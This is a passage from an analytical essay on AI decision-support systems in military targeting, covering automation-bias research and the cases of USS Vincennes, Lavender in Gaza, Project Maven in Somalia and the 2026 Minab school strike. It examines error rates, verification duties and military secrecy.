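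Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, found no clear effect of AI advice. They asked trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to act as gunners protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each filmed scene, a person pulled out either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and the participant chose whether to shoot. Some scenes had a correct label of the kind image-recognition software produces, some had a wrong one, and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to the decisions of the 54 participants who saw clear footage or the 27 others who saw blurred footage.

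The samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. The participants could also see the object, whereas nobody can tell by looking at a man whether a score based on his phone records is right. Most participants felt sure of their decisions even when wrong, and they were more confident with the blurred footage than with the clear. A reviewer's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to which cases need a second look.

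### Rare errors and heavy workloads

Making the machine more accurate can make its reviewers less attentive. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked 40 people to supervise an automated system in a flight simulation while doing two other tasks. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. When supervising was the only task, people noticed failures efficiently in both conditions.

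People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images, similar to baggage scans, for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer looking for a few wrongly flagged civilians among many correct flags has a similar task, though reading a file takes longer than searching an image.

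Human review can be weakest when the machine suddenly fails, because reviewers have become used to agreeing with it. Suppose an improved system wrongly flags 10 civilians in every 1,000 instead of 100, and the reviewers' detection rate falls from 60% to 30%. Seven civilians remain on the list instead of 40, so the improvement still helps. But if the enemy changes tactics and the machine again flags 100 civilians, reviewers who still catch 30% will leave 70 on the list, compared with 40 before the improvement.

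A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, mostly of studies in healthcare, lists workload, task complexity and time constraints among the conditions that encourage automation bias. Even unbiased reviewers may not have time to check every flag properly. If five officers share 1,000 flags and each works for eight hours, they can spend 2.4 minutes on each flag. If it takes 20 minutes to obtain new information about a candidate, they can check only 120 candidates properly. Those 120 would include about 12 civilians, and a check with a 60% detection rate would catch about seven of them. To find more, the army would need more officers, fewer flags, or a rule that nobody may approve an unchecked candidate.

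Accountability can help, depending on what people are accountable for. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An officer judged by the number of targets processed has a different incentive. Concern about blame may also make officers more willing to approve an attack that a machine has recommended. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite finds that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. This ought to encourage officers to hold fire, but they may come to see approving the machine's recommendation as the default and feel that they are taking action only if they reject it.

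### Does a human decision secure compliance with the law?

Dorsey and Bo worry that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort human oversight until it involves little judgement. Dorsey adds that armies were already replacing complex judgements with numbers before AI, such as cut-off values for expected civilian casualties, and that AI systems extend this practice, but grants that the same tools can sometimes help prevent violations. The argument is mainly about proportionality, but it also applies to a target's status, because an officer who checks only whether a score exceeds 0.8 has not considered whether the evidence supports that score.

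Other scholars reply that human judgement was never as good as this criticism implies. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and reliably acts on that reasoning. Real soldiers are affected by cognitive and social biases, fear, anger and physical limits, especially in combat. Heller expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the law better than human soldiers can. The strikes on the Razzo homes in Mosul and on the aid worker in Kabul support at least the point about flawed human judgement, since the published accounts attribute both to human reasoning.

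But human fallibility is an awkward argument for decision support, because its safety depends on the same fallible people correcting the machine. If officers are as biased, tired and frightened as Heller says, Dorsey and Bo are right to doubt officers' oversight of the machine. The two sides agree about much of the psychology, but Heller would rely more on machines once they outperform soldiers, while Dorsey and Bo want regulators to pay more attention to the risks of decision support.

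A fair comparison of the machine's errors with those of real people must include how they perform together. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks. So even if a machine beats skilled analysts in a test, the two together could do worse than the machine alone.

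The comparison also has to include the number of attacks. If analysts without software propose 50 targets a month and 8% are civilian, the list includes four civilians. With the software and the better reviewer from the first example, they approve 895 targets, of which 4.5%, or 40, are civilian. The error rate almost halves, but the list includes ten times as many civilians. Dorsey warns of more civilian harm from this combination of speed and scale. Supporters of the software could answer that 855 correct targets instead of 46 might shorten the war, which can't be judged from the error rate alone.

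Heller also argues that machines do not really decide whom to kill, because they carry out rules from people who have already decided which kinds of person or object a weapon will attack. This argument fits a system with a short list of military vehicles better than one that learns its own proxy features from thousands of files, since nobody may know which traits the second system relies on. Heller would replace the demand for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons with "meaningful human certification". If certification depends on showing that a system complies with the law in realistic conditions, it is limited by the same shortage of cases with known status that makes calibration hard to check in war.

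People also disagree about whether human judgement matters only because it reduces errors. If that is its only value, a sufficiently accurate machine could replace it. But the people who plan or decide on an attack have a duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, however low their error rate already is. An officer who approves a proposal without opening a file they had time to read has not met that duty, even if the target turns out to be a military objective.

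## What do the known cases show?

Most public evidence about real targeting decisions comes from inquiries into mistakes and from insiders who talked to journalists. The Pentagon published much of its inquiry into the USS Vincennes, but most of what is known about Israel's Lavender system comes from anonymous officers whose account the Israeli military disputes.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iran's air force. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

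The ship's Aegis combat system recorded what its sensors detected, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American investigation, could compare the recordings with what the crew had reported during the encounter.

| | Ship's recordings | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, about 12,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending, about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
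| Transponder signal | A type that civilian and military aircraft both use | A military type, with a code the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

A transponder is a radio device on an aircraft that answers queries with a code. The investigators thought the operator had probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment was still set to query the airfield after the airliner had left.

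The combat system had the right measurements of the airliner, but the aircraft's label was "unknown, assumed enemy", which the crew routinely gave to aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas. Kahn and colleagues' statement that the system had correctly identified the airliner therefore needs some qualification.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They had received intelligence that F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas and that Iran might strike around the American holiday on 4 July. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings, though it could not have received those sent on a military frequency. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and another crew member searched the airline timetable but overlooked the flight. Fogarty concluded that stress and expectation had led crew members to distort the data unconsciously, and called this "scenario fulfillment".

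Another possible explanation for the reported descent is that the crew read data for the wrong aircraft. The ship first tracked the airliner as number 4474, but the network then changed its number to 4131 and gave 4474 to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who then looked up 4474 would have seen that aircraft's descent. If that happened, the numbering system was at fault as well as the crew's psychology. The display also made it harder to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, because operators had to compare successive altitude readings.

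Suppose the crew began with a probability of 0.10 that an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was an attacking fighter. If a descent is ten times as probable for an attacker as for an airliner, and a military code is twenty times as probable, then combining the two reports correctly raises the probability to 0.96, even though the aircraft was an airliner. If the crew had instead noted only the climb, and a climb is three times as probable for an airliner as for an attacker, the probability would have fallen to 0.04.

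But they could have given the reports less weight. A crew member who expects an F-14 may report a descent whichever aircraft is approaching, so the report is weaker evidence than the altitude reading itself. Several people repeating "F-14" to one another add little further evidence. The captain had less than five minutes to work this out during a gun battle, but the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

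### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described the Lavender system in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said the system used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely each person was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

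That number depended on the army's threshold, which changed during the war. One officer said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to propose police officers and civil defence workers.

According to the officers, the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Reviewers then typically spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

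The Israeli military denied using "an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the military's own rules.

Later that month the Guardian reported on a video of a 2023 talk by a data science chief from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The officer, introduced as Colonel Yoav, described software used during the 2021 fighting to look for people who resembled known Hamas members, and said that humans made the decisions. The talk is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of the military's denial, but it does not show how officers used Lavender after October 2023 or how carefully they reviewed its proposals.

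Both sides agree that a system brought together intelligence on suspected members of armed groups. They disagree about whether it made predictions and whether officers treated its output as a list of targets. If Abraham's sources are right, errors could have entered at several stages. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider fighters. Others said that a marked phone might have passed to someone else, and that some strikes hit homes after the intended target had left.

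In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported figures from a classified Israeli intelligence database, which listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up 17% of the total. The Israeli military disputed the figures. Even if they are right, Lavender's error rate cannot be calculated from them, because the dead include bystanders and people killed in attacks that did not involve the system. Some dead fighters may also be missing from the list.

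### What the 10% could mean

If staff drew their sample from people whom Lavender had marked, as the officers said, the 10% is the share of flags that were wrong. Of 37,000 people marked, 3,700 would then not have been affiliated with Hamas. The 10% cannot be the false positive rate, which is the share of all civilians who were marked, because 10% of Gaza's civilians would be more than 200,000 people, far more than the system reportedly marked. The false positive rate would have been about 0.16%, close to the 0.18% of one of the SKYNET classifiers.

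The 10% figure is imprecise. If the sample contained 400 people and 40 were errors, sampling error alone would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 13%. The accuracy of the check matters more. If the staff mainly reread the intelligence that Lavender had already used, they would have failed to notice errors where people's data looked suspicious for innocent reasons, and the true share of errors would be higher.

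Affiliation with Hamas also does not determine a person's legal status. Suppose 90 of every 100 people marked were affiliated, but 15 of those 90 did only civilian work. On the ICRC's reading of the law, 25 of the 100 would be civilians, but checking a sample for affiliation would still give an error rate of 10%.

The 10% applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. Suppose a system first marks 10,000 people, 10% of them wrongly, and the army then lowers the threshold, which adds 20,000 more, 40% of them wrongly. The system has now wrongly marked 9,000 of 30,000 people, or 30%, but an army that relied on the first sample would still quote 10%.

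Even a perfect sample would not have shown whether the ratings were calibrated, because the staff would have had to compare people with different ratings. The table shows two invented systems, each with 40 errors among 400 people.

| Rating | People checked | Errors in the first system | Errors in the second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| 85 | 200 | 30 | 20 |

In the first system, the ratings match the actual shares of affiliated people, 95% and 85%. In the second, people rated 95 are no more likely to be affiliated than people rated 85, so an officer who reserved the brief check for the higher ratings would gain nothing. Both systems have the same 10% error rate. That figure also doesn't cover people below the threshold. Lavender's ratings may never have been meant as percentages.

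### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven is an American military programme that trains software to detect people, vehicles and other objects in images and video, and combines data from drones, satellites and other sources. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, a decision support system built by Palantir.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the American military began using Maven in Somalia in December 2017, at the Baledogle airbase. Its source is the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the programme. Developers had first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, where American forces had been attacking insurgents, chiefly al-Shabaab, for over a decade.

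Shabibi's analysis, which Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026, found that civilian harm rose after Maven arrived. It found no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The Intercept's version is titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

The two findings need different amounts of evidence. Advocates who say that Maven spared civilians have to supply evidence, and a rise in harm makes their claim harder to defend. To show that Maven caused the rise, a researcher would also have to rule out other changes that happened at about the same time.

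One of them was the rules on strikes. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump relaxed them by declaring parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) counted 34 American strikes in the last nine months of 2017, more than in 2012 to 2016 combined, and 47 in 2018. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

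More strikes can increase total harm even if each becomes safer, so harm per strike would be a better measure. But harm per strike would also rise if commanders accepted weaker evidence, whether or not they used the software, and it would appear to rise if journalists and monitors became better at documenting deaths.

These doubts do not rule out harm from Maven. The software may have made the additional strikes possible, in which case comparing only the harm per strike would miss its main effect. If officers used it in only a fifth of the strikes, a large increase in errors among those could change the average only slightly.

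Researchers could separate these possibilities if they knew which strikes had used Maven and compared them with similar strikes that had not. Shabibi notes that the number of AI-aided strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified. Those countries would also be poor comparison groups for Somalia, because Maven arrived in all three countries in the same month.

A single strike can show more about how the software influenced a decision. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said the three were farm workers on their way home. The American military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm and has not released the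 results of a second review.

On this account, the software did what its developers had built it to do, because it detected a vehicle that was there. Whether the occupants were fighters was a separate question. If the software finds 99% of vehicles regardless of who is inside, a detection has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the occupants' status, so the case for attacking them has to come from other evidence, such as how the vehicle behaved near the compound.

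### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. An Iranian prosecutor counted 156 dead, and some earlier reports gave 175 or more.

President Trump has repeatedly expressed doubt that the United States was responsible. But in March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary American military investigation had found that a Tomahawk missile hit the school because of a targeting mistake.

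The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence cut the building off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a painted sports field appeared on the asphalt. A Human Rights Watch (2026) map also shows the compound divided into separate sections.

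Yet data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building a military target, and officers at Central Command, which ran the war, used those data to set the coordinates. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) likewise cites people familiar with the strike who said the building was on a target list. The missile seems to have hit the building the planners chose, and the error seems to have been in classifying that building as a military target.

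Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in June that at least one American analyst had noticed the change (translated by the Russian site InoSMI as *Обо всем знали*, "They knew about everything", 2026). In 2019 the analyst recorded that the site now seemed to contain a school, but used a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Other staff reviewed the site several times in later years without correcting the database. At least two of the tools analysts use to comment on images have never been connected to it.

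The official database dates from the 1980s and depends on manual data entry. A former senior intelligence official told Manson that some entries for low-priority areas were 10 to 20 years out of date in the mid-2010s. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, updating several thousand old targets there took more than a year. The New York Times cited the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, to which outdated maps contributed, as a precedent. The CIA's director told Congress that year that database maintenance had suffered because staff were "spread thin".

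Sources cited in Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to supply targets at the start of the war.

These accounts come mostly from anonymous officials, but they are consistent, and together they show where the reasoning failed. Suppose the original label had a 0.95 probability of being right, and that 3% of such buildings pass into civilian use each year. After ten years without a new observation, the probability should have fallen to about 0.70. Suppose an image then showed a playground, and that such an image is a hundred times as probable at a school as at a military building. The probability should then have fallen to about 0.02.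 As far as the reports show, neither update was made. The label had no expiry date, and the analyst's observation never reached the people who relied on the label.

The repeated reviews may have made the entry look more reliable. If a reviewer confirms an old label without looking at a new image, the review adds no evidence, but a later user may count each review as a separate confirmation.

Whether fuller checks were feasible matters for the duty to verify. The New York Times notes that officers sometimes do not verify information in a fast-moving situation, such as the opening days of a war. But 25 senators pointed out in a letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The site was also fixed and had been in the database for years, so officers had much longer than the first day of fighting to check it.

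### Did an AI system contribute to the Minab strike?

American forces used AI heavily in the campaign. Senior officials said the military relied on the Maven Smart System to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons, Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets within Maven on the first day. According to the New York Times, however, Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

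None of this shows that AI selected the school. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered the possibility. The officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and attributed it to human failings. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, published by heise online, also concluded that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive part.

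A second Bloomberg investigation, in September, complicated this account. It cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who listed overreliance on AI among several causes. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) summarised the investigation briefly, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, retells it at greater length. That headline overstates the findings the article describes, which also include outdated intelligence and deep cuts to the staff who worked on protecting civilians.

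According to Erfan's summary, Maven helped cut the work of building and checking target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

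The March and September accounts are compatible. A person or an old database could have supplied the false label, and staff could still have relied on software to notice that it was out of date. That would be an error of omission, with staff treating the absence of a warning as evidence that the label was current. The strength of that evidence depends on how often Maven flagged outdated entries. If it flagged none of them, the absence of a warning had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was not evidence either way.

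Speed may have mattered more than any single output. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If only one entry in 200 was out of date and concealed a civilian site, a list of 1,000 would contain five such sites. The old database would have had the same fault in a slower campaign, but people would have had more time to find it, and commanders could have stopped after the first discovery. But software that compared the database with recent images might have caught the error quickly, which is an argument for using more AI in this work.

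It is also unclear how much the staff cuts contributed. According to Erfan's summary, Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the centre from updating "no-strike lists" of protected places (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). But the database errors began years before the cuts, and a larger team would have had to find the 2019 note or a recent image to prevent the strike.

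### What secrecy prevents outsiders from checking

These cases cannot be used to calculate how often targeting systems are wrong. They became public because something had apparently gone wrong, so they are not a random sample of targets. If one target out of 1,000 is known to have been a school, that does not mean the error rate is 0.1%, because outsiders do not know how many of the other 999 were also mistakes.

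Estimating that rate requires knowing what each target turned out to be. The Pentagon has not published its findings on Minab, and officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had restricted access to the interviews with those involved, and that after the strike nobody had ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review of the intelligence. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review.

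Evidence from the other side is limited too. The Associated Press reports that Iran shut down the internet, kept most foreign journalists out and used the victims in its propaganda. Airwars therefore had to match names across many sources, which took months for one incident. It would be much harder to do the same for an unidentified man in a car, whose status would still be in dispute after he was named.

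The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave Congress its annual report on civilian casualties in August but did not release it publicly. In it, the Pentagon reportedly claims that American strikes on boats killed no civilians. Without the evidence for each strike, a reader cannot tell whether there were no civilians or officials classified everyone on board as a lawful target.

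Figures on the software are just as scarce. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has changed since then. The figures also measured only object recognition, and a system that recognises every lorry correctly may still be unable to identify which lorries are military objectives. A single accuracy figure also leaves out how often the system wrongly flags civilian objects and how many civilian objects it encounters.

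Armed forces have a reason to keep some of this secret. Enemy fighters who knew which features a system relied on and where its threshold lay could avoid detection or fake the signs at civilian buildings. But a military could publish the share of past flags that proved wrong without revealing the features, or let independent auditors with security clearance examine the rest. The threshold is harder to disclose safely, but without it outsiders cannot tell how many civilian deaths the military was prepared to risk for each correct attack.

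The armed forces need outcome records to test their own systems, even if those records stay secret. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the civilian protection centre. According to that report, the centre let most of its employees go, abandoned a database of records, and was building an AI assistant to make the work faster.
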